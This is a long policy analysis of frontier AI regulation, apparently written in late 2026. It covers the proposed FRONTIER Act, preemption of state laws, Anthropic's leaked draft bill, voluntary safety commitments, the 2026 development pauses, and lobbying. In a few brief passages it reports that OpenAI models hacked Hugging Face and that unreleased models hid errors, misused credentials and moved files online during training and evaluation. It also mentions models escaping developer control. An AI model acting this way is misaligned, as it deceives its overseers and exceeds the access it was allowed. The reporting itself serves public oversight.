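Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Neither Biden's order nor SB 53 gave officials the power to stop a release.

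Suppose the Secretary decides on 1 March that a newly released model could let criminals shut down a power grid within days. The Secretary could issue a provisional order at once, without warning the developer if there were no time. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have up to 30 days to decide. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed with new findings. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million a day, and a person who disobeyed willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

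This gives one official a lot of power. The Secretary or the Secretary's appointee would conduct the hearing. Until a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so a company might lose six weeks of sales before a judge could consider whether the evidence justified the suspension. The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", is also a concern. Read literally, it requires the risk to be present or impending but not the harm, so a model could qualify even if any harm is years away.

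The bill would also limit the government by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. To suspend an Anthropic model on those grounds, an administration would have to give written reasons and eventually defend them in court.

The suspension power would replace only part of what SB 1047 contained. The Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, and a developer could legally release a very dangerous model until an order arrived. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, but probably not a stranger running a downloaded copy. No clause requires developers to have the ability to shut a model down in place before the government issues an order.

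### Earlier attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December (Federal Register, 2025).

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but Trump's order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law does not concern catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order.

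### What changed between the June draft and the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan had first released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. They argued that AI systems built in one state reach all 50, so protection should not depend on a person's zip code, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

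Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors turned the draft's frontier provisions into the stand-alone FRONTIER Act. They kept licensed verifiers but moved the power to license them from the director of CAISI to the new Under Secretary. The June draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, but the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection.

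The biggest change was to preemption. The sponsors' June draft would have overridden any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but only for three years. Its transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years. The July version would override fewer kinds of state law, but neither its preemption nor its federal duties would expire.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

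Under Section 9, states could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments, or incident reporting. A court might read "new" as excluding duties that states had already enacted. But the sponsors intend the ban to cover those duties too, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

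The bill would preserve other state laws that protect children or apply to everyone, which should include ordinary negligence law. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because section 9 concerns what developers disclose, not what their employees report.

A state might even be able to pass a ban on unsafe releases or a shutdown duty like those in SB 1047, since neither is clearly about transparency, audits or incident reports. A developer could object that another part of section 9 protects state rules on the use of AI only if they place no duties on developers over training or release. But that condition limits an exception and does not itself ban such duties, so the state would have the better argument, though it could still lose.

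Preemption could also leave a temporary gap. Section 9 has no start date, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, California could immediately lose its power to enforce frameworks that have been compulsory since January 2026, and the federal duty to publish them might not begin until July 2028. The Under Secretary would have until late December 2027 to set up a way to report incidents. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption of each state duty until its federal replacement took effect.

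Once all its parts were in force, the FRONTIER Act would still be stricter overall for the largest developers than any of the three state laws. But if a new danger appeared in 2029 and Congress could not agree on a response, the Act would prevent states such as California from adding an incident category or requiring a new kind of audit.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

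These thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop anything. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. In the power grid example, the model would stay available while the two sides argued, whereas the FRONTIER Act would suspend it during that time.

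The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. A court would hear about that harm anyway, because the department would have to prove the risk. But a judge weighing the two harms could take the omission as a reason to favor the developer.

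Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Such competition is a serious problem when the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act has less of this problem because it licenses the verifiers of very large developers, but it doesn't license the auditors who check compliance with frameworks.

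Anthropic's preemption clause covers the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act's, but Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need an act of Congress.

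Hashim credits the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. There is also a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a government that can suspend a model on its own authority could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less flattering, arguing that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone.

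Congress could address much of Anthropic's concern without leaving a dangerous model in use. It could let the Secretary suspend a model for a week and require a court's approval for any longer suspension.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

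### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Congress had little chance of passing any of these texts before the elections. In mid-September, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that a few senators were still trying. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse).

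Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democratic commission quickly rejected the June draft, so the new majority may want stricter duties, narrower preemption or both.

Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for light regulation that both sides could accept. Preemption is an obvious concession for Democrats to offer, because Trump has wanted it since 2025, and they could ask for audits or a suspension power in return. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue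 but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard.

The state laws stand until Congress acts, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In the table, "none reported" means press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no such duty.

| Duty | State law | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | State duties after preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California now; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Large developers, with federal minimum requirements | Provisions on company security | Overridden by the FRONTIER Act; public disclosure duties overridden by Anthropic's draft |
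| Submit to outside checks | Illinois, from 2028 | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for very large developers | Registered evaluators without licenses | Overridden by both |
| Report incidents | California within 15 days; New York within 72 hours from 2027 | Within 72 hours, even without injuries | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Overridden by both |
| Report training plans and computing clusters | None | None | None reported | States probably could not require reports on training plans under the FRONTIER Act |
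| Protect whistleblowers | California, for some employees | None | None reported | Probably survive the FRONTIER Act |
| Be able to shut a model down | None | None | None reported | States could probably add this under the FRONTIER Act |
| Stop using or releasing a dangerous model | Only if the developer's framework requires it | If the Commerce Secretary orders it | If a federal court orders it | States could probably add a ban under the FRONTIER Act, but could not suspend models under Anthropic's draft |

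## Do developers still do what the rules do not demand?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused work on some of their models, brought in outside evaluators and disclosed incidents, mostly without any American law requiring it. Both had already weakened their written promises to halt dangerous models.

It is hard to show that dropping a requirement changed what developers did, because most of the dropped requirements never took effect and there is no earlier compliance to compare with. Executive Order 14110 did require companies to submit reports, but those reports were confidential. The best remaining evidence is what developers voluntarily promised and whether they did it.

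### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, three days before Biden signed his executive order on AI. British ministers had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and the paper listed practices those policies could include. One was preparing to pause training, or restrict access to a released model, if the model reached a risk threshold before the promised safeguards were ready. Others were letting outsiders test models before release, including versions without safeguards, and telling governments about incidents and near misses. The government called the list a "potential menu" and told readers not to treat it as mandatory policy.

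In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

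As written, this promise covered more than SB 1047's final ban, which would have let a developer finish training a dangerous model. But each company set its own thresholds and could change its approach if it published its reasons. The promises on the other practices were looser. Companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, but they only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks. They made no specific promise to report incidents.

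### How the promise to halt changed

| Date | Framework | Position on halting |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Pause training if safety measures fall behind, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | No release above "medium" risk |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Promise kept, but Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
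| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | "High" risk models allowed with safeguards; "critical" ones considered if a rival has released a similar model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | General promise dropped; promised delays depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Adds that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases too |

The OpenAI entries are based on Fortune (2025). An outside critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's second version "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

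Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company abandoned that promise because, if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

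Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its "highly capable" model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match their precautions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research is speeding up dramatically because of automation. So neither promise would apply to a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at AI research, although Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against biological misuse.

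This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. The company published its reasons, as the commitments require when an approach changes. But that clause allows changes to how companies keep risks below their thresholds, and it is a stretch to read it as letting them proceed when they can't keep risks that low. OpenAI's exception for "critical" models has the same problem, since a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer. A company could avoid the conflict by defining its thresholds by the risk it adds to what rivals already impose, because the Seoul text leaves the choice of measure open.

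Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they still preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment.

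### The pauses of 2026

Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever actually pause. Within nine months both it and OpenAI had done so, at least briefly.

OpenAI acted first, after its models hacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

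On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical threshold. It planned to release the model with stronger safeguards, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they were sufficient.

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company delayed the model's release and its use by employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could continue if safety work was unsatisfactory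 in January.

Neither American law nor Anthropic's own policy required this delay, so a company that drops a promise may still do what it had promised. But these pauses were a mild test. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons. A six-week delay that investors accept is weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while a rival took its customers.

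### Test results and outside evaluators

Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models, as well as internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. They must include test results, the company's estimate of the overall risk, and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic also promises to disclose each redaction.

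This goes beyond what most companies publish, but it can't show what developers would disclose without rules, because California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments since January 2026. Williams and Freund found the contents of the Risk Reports broadly consistent with SB 53 and the EU Code.

Outside evaluation is a better test of what developers do voluntarily, because no American law yet requires it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator might notice a skipped test within days, long before a yearly audit would reveal it.

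Developers still decide which outsiders may review their work and what those reviewers may examine. When OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face hack, the terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.

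Anthropic also commits to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This resembles the audit that legislators cut from SB 53. But the reviewer checks procedures, not results, and Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings.

Voluntary promises may also be harder to enforce than they look. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties and left "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" in its older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. California's Attorney General may be unable to fine a company under SB 53 for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary document.

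### Incidents that companies chose to disclose

On 16 September 2026, two months after disclosing the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and evaluation, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

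Most of these look like the near misses that the UK paper recommended companies report in 2023 and that SB 53 mostly leaves out. OpenAI therefore probably disclosed more than California law required.

OpenAI disclosed six incidents, but nobody outside the company knows how many it left out. The six could be nearly all of them or only the least embarrassing of a much larger number. The German website hack that Reuters linked to OpenAI that month had gone undisclosed since May, so there is reason not to assume the list was complete.

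### Grading companies against a standard that moves

METR (2025) compared nine newer company policies with a list of components it had found in earlier ones. The list included commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerged before the right safeguards were ready. METR kept that component on its list in March 2025, although no American law required such a commitment. The comparison covers only what companies have written, so it can't show whether they would stop.

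Evidence of performance is scarcer and often comes from the company itself. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system at least as good at getting past the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. The goal was specific and had a deadline and a stated method, but Anthropic both chose the goal and assessed the result.

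A grader who uses a government document as an outside standard must decide what to do when governments stop asking for something it lists. The UK paper lists seven practices for managing risk as models become more capable, including preparing to pause. Suppose a grader gives one point for each. A company that does all seven scores 100%, and one that does everything except prepare to pause scores 86%. If the grader then removes that practice because no current law requires it, both companies score 100%. The second company's grade has risen by 14 percentage points although the company has changed nothing.

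A company that did everything else would score 93% if it got half a point for a conditional promise like Anthropic's. That is a reasonable compromise, but it treats a promise that may never apply as half as good as a firm one.

Graders have little reason to drop an element from their list just because a government has lost interest in it. The UK government now labels its request for company policies as the work of the 2022 to 2024 Conservative government, but the practices were never binding, so the change of government did not repeal them. Current law is the right standard for judging compliance, but graders have to use the same list every year to judge whether a company's precautions have weakened since 2023.

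### Does voluntary practice make the duties needless?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how good practice could spread without a law. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". The spread of embedded evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI is consistent with this account, though OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face hack, and the White House had backed similar steps.

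Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate", and that by competing at the frontier the company also pushes others to build powerful models faster. Recruits might also praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear praise.

The companies no longer argue that voluntary practice is enough. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it thought one company could not sustain it alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This resembles the pre-training judgment that legislators removed from SB 1047, a bill OpenAI opposed.

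Amodei's own proposals show how much competition limits what a company will do alone. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more powerful model to help develop the next one, but Anthropic will try 14 days.

The evidence therefore suggests that developers do more than the law requires when they see a danger and can respond without a large setback, but they have rewritten promises that might force them to fall behind competitors. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't show that a duty is unnecessary for a developer that keeps its incidents private and invites no outside scrutiny.

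## What explains the reversals?

Competition helps explain why developers rewrote their own promises, but not why governments dropped requirements that would have applied to every competitor at once. Industry pressure best explains the requirements that California and New York deleted. The federal reports ended mainly because one president could cancel what another had ordered. EU drafters answered many objections by fixing a requirement instead of removing it. Visible danger explains why some requirements returned in 2026, although several were already being restored before that year's best-known incident.

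### Four arguments and what they predict

One explanation is that industry pressure leads officials to cut the duties developers object to most. Some duties would have cost developers money or limited their control over releases. Developers have access to the officials who decide, and can give or withhold things those officials want, such as jobs, campaign money or a signature on a voluntary code.

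A rival account gives the critics more credit. Some duties were vague, premature or impossible to meet, critics explained why, and lawmakers listened.

A simpler explanation is that many duties were easy to drop because they existed only in an order, bill or draft that a few people could change. This explains how the duties could be dropped, but not why anyone wanted to drop them.

The last argument is that officials ask more of developers when danger looks close, and less when they are worried about economic growth or China.

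| Explanation | Which duties fall | When they fall | When they return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pressure | Those that developers find most costly | Soon after lobbying, in the way lobbyists asked | When large developers stop objecting |
| Sound objections | Those with a real defect that nobody can repair | Once critics identify the defect | When someone solves the problem |
| Easily undone instruments | Those in orders, bills and drafts, whatever their content | When a new leader takes office or a deadline forces a deal | At any time, but insecurely unless in a statute |
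| Attention and evidence | Those against dangers nobody has yet seen | When growth and competition dominate politics | After an incident or an alarming test result |

Company pressure and sound objections are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a company with a good argument against a requirement usually also benefits if it is dropped or weakened. The most useful cases for separating them are those where lawmakers removed a duty even after fixing its defect, or kept one that companies had fought hard against.

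### Letters on SB 1047 and SB 53

Opponents of SB 1047 wrote many of their letters in the last weeks of the 2024 session. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's position in AI. OpenAI (2024) argued on 21 August that AI needed federal rules, as the telephone and the internet had. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) requested a veto the next day, arguing that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition. Very few of them can have planned to spend $100 million training a model, so most were not trying to avoid duties of their own.

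The lobbying coincided with real concessions. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic placed the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that Wiener acknowledged the amendments reflected many of the industry's concerns. Newsom still vetoed the bill, mostly because of its scope.

The evidence of pressure is clearer for SB 53. On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking the state to avoid duplicating other governments' rules (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). In a passage quoted by the trade publication PYMNTS, he described the EU Code as creating "requirements similar to many being contemplated in California".

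Legislators narrowed SB 53 on 29 August and again on 5 September. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns". This attribution is the best evidence of industry influence in any of these cases, because it comes from the Legislature's own staff. OpenAI still didn't get everything it wanted, since SB 53 lets the state recognize equivalent federal rules but not a signature on the EU Code.

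### What the money can show

Published totals for lobbying and campaign spending come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, and Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
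|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, lobbying California | 2024 | Nearly $140,000 | CalMatters |
| OpenAI, lobbying California | 2025 | Over $155,000 | CalMatters |
| Anthropic, lobbying California | 2025 | Over $200,000 | CalMatters |
| Google, lobbying California | 2025 | Over $3.5 million | CalMatters |
| Meta, lobbying California | 2025 | At least $4.6 million | CalMatters |
| All clients, fees to federal lobbyists for AI work | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Bloomberg Government |
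| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, on EU technology rules | 2025 | Over €35 million | SOMO |
| AI political groups on both sides, races for Congress | 2026 elections | $79 million | Stan |

The company totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so they can't show what it spent on one bill. Google, for example, spent $10.7 million in California in the summer of 2024, about 41 times its quarterly average earlier that year, but CalMatters (2024) reported that it was also fighting over a plan to make technology companies pay for journalism. Companies that spend more also aren't necessarily more opposed to regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53 and spent more than OpenAI in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws in the same year that federal lobbying reached a record.

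Campaign money came too late to explain the earliest losses. Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation and a national law overriding the states, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. By then Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Trump had revoked Biden's order. The money could have affected SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because legislators may fear spending before it happens. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a group that favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that a large campaign fund has "a chilling effect" on legislators. Such an effect is plausible but would be hard to detect in a voting record.

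Supporters of regulation also spent heavily. By late June 2026 they had put nearly $28 million into elections, compared with $22 million from groups that wanted more freedom for developers (Fortune, 2026). Public First Action, the main pro-regulation group, had raised $80 million by its own account, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the affiliated political network.

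The two sides clashed most directly over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, in a New York congressional primary. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result gives little evidence about whether voters wanted weaker rules. In October, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

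### Access and pressure in Brussels

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that the EU Code's drafters held special workshops for model developers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organizations could not attend, and mostly took part by submitting written questions and voting on them. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025).

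The investigators also obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made almost exactly that change. This fits the pressure explanation well, although the drafters gave a legal reason for it and may have believed that reason.

Companies had unusual leverage because the Code was voluntary. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading American companies. They argued that the Commission was giving away its advantage, since it could make the Code official without any signatures and companies would still have to comply with the AI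 Act.

The US government also pressured the EU. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported in April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the Code in its current form. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that American companies were still "very proactive" and that the new administration had not led them to pull back. The official was describing the companies' behavior, so the remark doesn't show whether the letter influenced the Commission.

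The final text of July 2025 is the main evidence that pressure alone does not explain the reversals. It again required developers to consider discrimination. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an industry commentary from the Disruptive Competition Project, had objected that lawmakers explicitly rejected compulsory outside assessments when they negotiated the AI Act. The drafters still kept outside evaluation as the general rule and dropped its delayed start. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had fought hardest over copyright, yet the final copyright chapter was firmer than the third draft. The companies did better on publication and security benchmarks, where the final text requires less than earlier drafts did.

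### Repairs and deletions

If sound objections drove the changes, we would expect lawmakers to have fixed the defects and kept the rest. The EU's drafters often did this. For example, they responded to the shortage of evaluators by adding an exception to the outside evaluation requirement instead of dropping the requirement. California legislators made similar repairs in June 2024, when they removed the judgment developers had to make before training and limited the shutdown duty to copies of a model that the developer controlled.

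The later deletions don't fit this explanation. The defect in the shutdown clause that alarmed open-weight developers had already been fixed when Wiener left the clause out of SB 53. Legislators had postponed the audit requirement to 2030 because auditors were scarce, but later deleted it. Milder changes could also have prevented trivial incident reports in California and clarified the vague release ban in New York.

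The objections may still have been sincere. The House Science Committee Democrats had no models to protect and still saw problems with SB 1047's basic design. Their concerns could justify starting over with a different bill, but don't explain why legislators then cut that second bill so much.

### How much depended on legal form

The reporting duties in Biden's order are the clearest case of a requirement that was easy to undo, because Trump could end them without a vote. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to AI innovation. Pressure from developers is a weaker explanation here, since OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 had praised Biden's order as "a valuable framework".

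That letter also shows how an easily revoked safeguard can weaken the case for a stronger one. OpenAI cited the order as evidence that the federal government was already dealing with AI risks. The order was revoked five months later, and California had no law to replace it.

Legal form can't explain why some clauses in a bill survived and others didn't. In July 2025, SB 53's requirements for audits and for published frameworks had the same legal standing, but legislators deleted only the audits. New York also dropped its release ban after the governor had signed it, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems after they had become law.

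### Did duties to disclose survive more often?

| Kind of duty | Federal order | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Reports to the government ended | Published frameworks kept; incident reports kept but narrowed | Published frameworks kept; incident reports kept but narrowed | Publication narrowed; incident deadlines added |
| Act | No safety standard to lose | Reasonable care, shutdown, release ban and cloud customer checks dropped | Release ban and required safeguards dropped | Release only if the developer judges the risk acceptable; developer sets its own security goal |
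| Be checked by others | None | Audits dropped | Audits dropped | Outside evaluation became the general rule |

In California and New York, all four main disclosure duties survived in some form, while all eight duties to act or submit to checks disappeared. Dividing the bills into duties differently would change these numbers but not the large contrast between them.

This pattern has important exceptions. The federal reporting requirement involved only disclosure, but it still ended. The EU kept a rule about release and a requirement for outside checks, and Illinois restored audits. California and New York also require large developers to follow their own frameworks, which is a duty to act, though each company decides what to promise in its framework.

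Industry pressure would produce this pattern because disclosure costs developers less than delaying a release. Sound objections would produce it too, because a company can describe its tests before scientists agree on the best ones. The smaller disclosures removed from SB 53 help distinguish the two explanations. A developer could state whether it can shut down its own model, or how much access it gave outside testers, with little work and no scientific standard. But these statements could have embarrassed a company or helped someone sue it, so pressure is the likelier reason for their removal.

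### Attention, evidence and the returns of 2026

Several requirements were dropped or weakened while governments were preoccupied with competition. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill" AI, and Virkkunen promised that the EU Code would add no extra burden, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission announced its plan to withdraw the AI Liability Directive that same month. But California had already softened SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, before Trump returned to office.

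Changes in the evidence of danger explain the reversals poorly. California's working group reported in June 2025 that the evidence had grown since March, but legislators narrowed SB 53 three months later. If officials simply followed the evidence, they would be expected to have strengthened the bill.

The evidence explanation fits the returns better, especially Trump's June 2026 order. CIO Dive reports that the White House changed its thinking after the debut of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is strikingly good at finding software vulnerabilities. The order covers only models that are good at hacking, as one would expect if officials were responding to Mythos. Pressure also shaped the order, because technology executives and some of Trump's advisers had called the earlier 90-day review too long.

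OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack only in July, after both houses in Illinois had passed their audit law and Obernolte and Trahan had published a federal draft that included audits and licensed verifiers. The hack therefore can't have started either effort. Illinois fits the pressure explanation better, because its audit requirement passed almost unopposed once OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

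The hack did change OpenAI's position on California legislation. In August the company asked for the wider incident rules that legislators had declined to write a year earlier. On 9 September it endorsed four more bills, including SB 813, which would require independent risk assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors (Nair, 2026). Those bills had already reached Newsom's desk, so here too the work had begun before OpenAI supported it.

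### The evidence dilemma

Even lawmakers who resisted all pressure would have faced a hard choice about when to regulate. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting "could leave society unprepared" if capabilities advance suddenly. The California Assembly committee quoted this warning in its analysis of SB 53.

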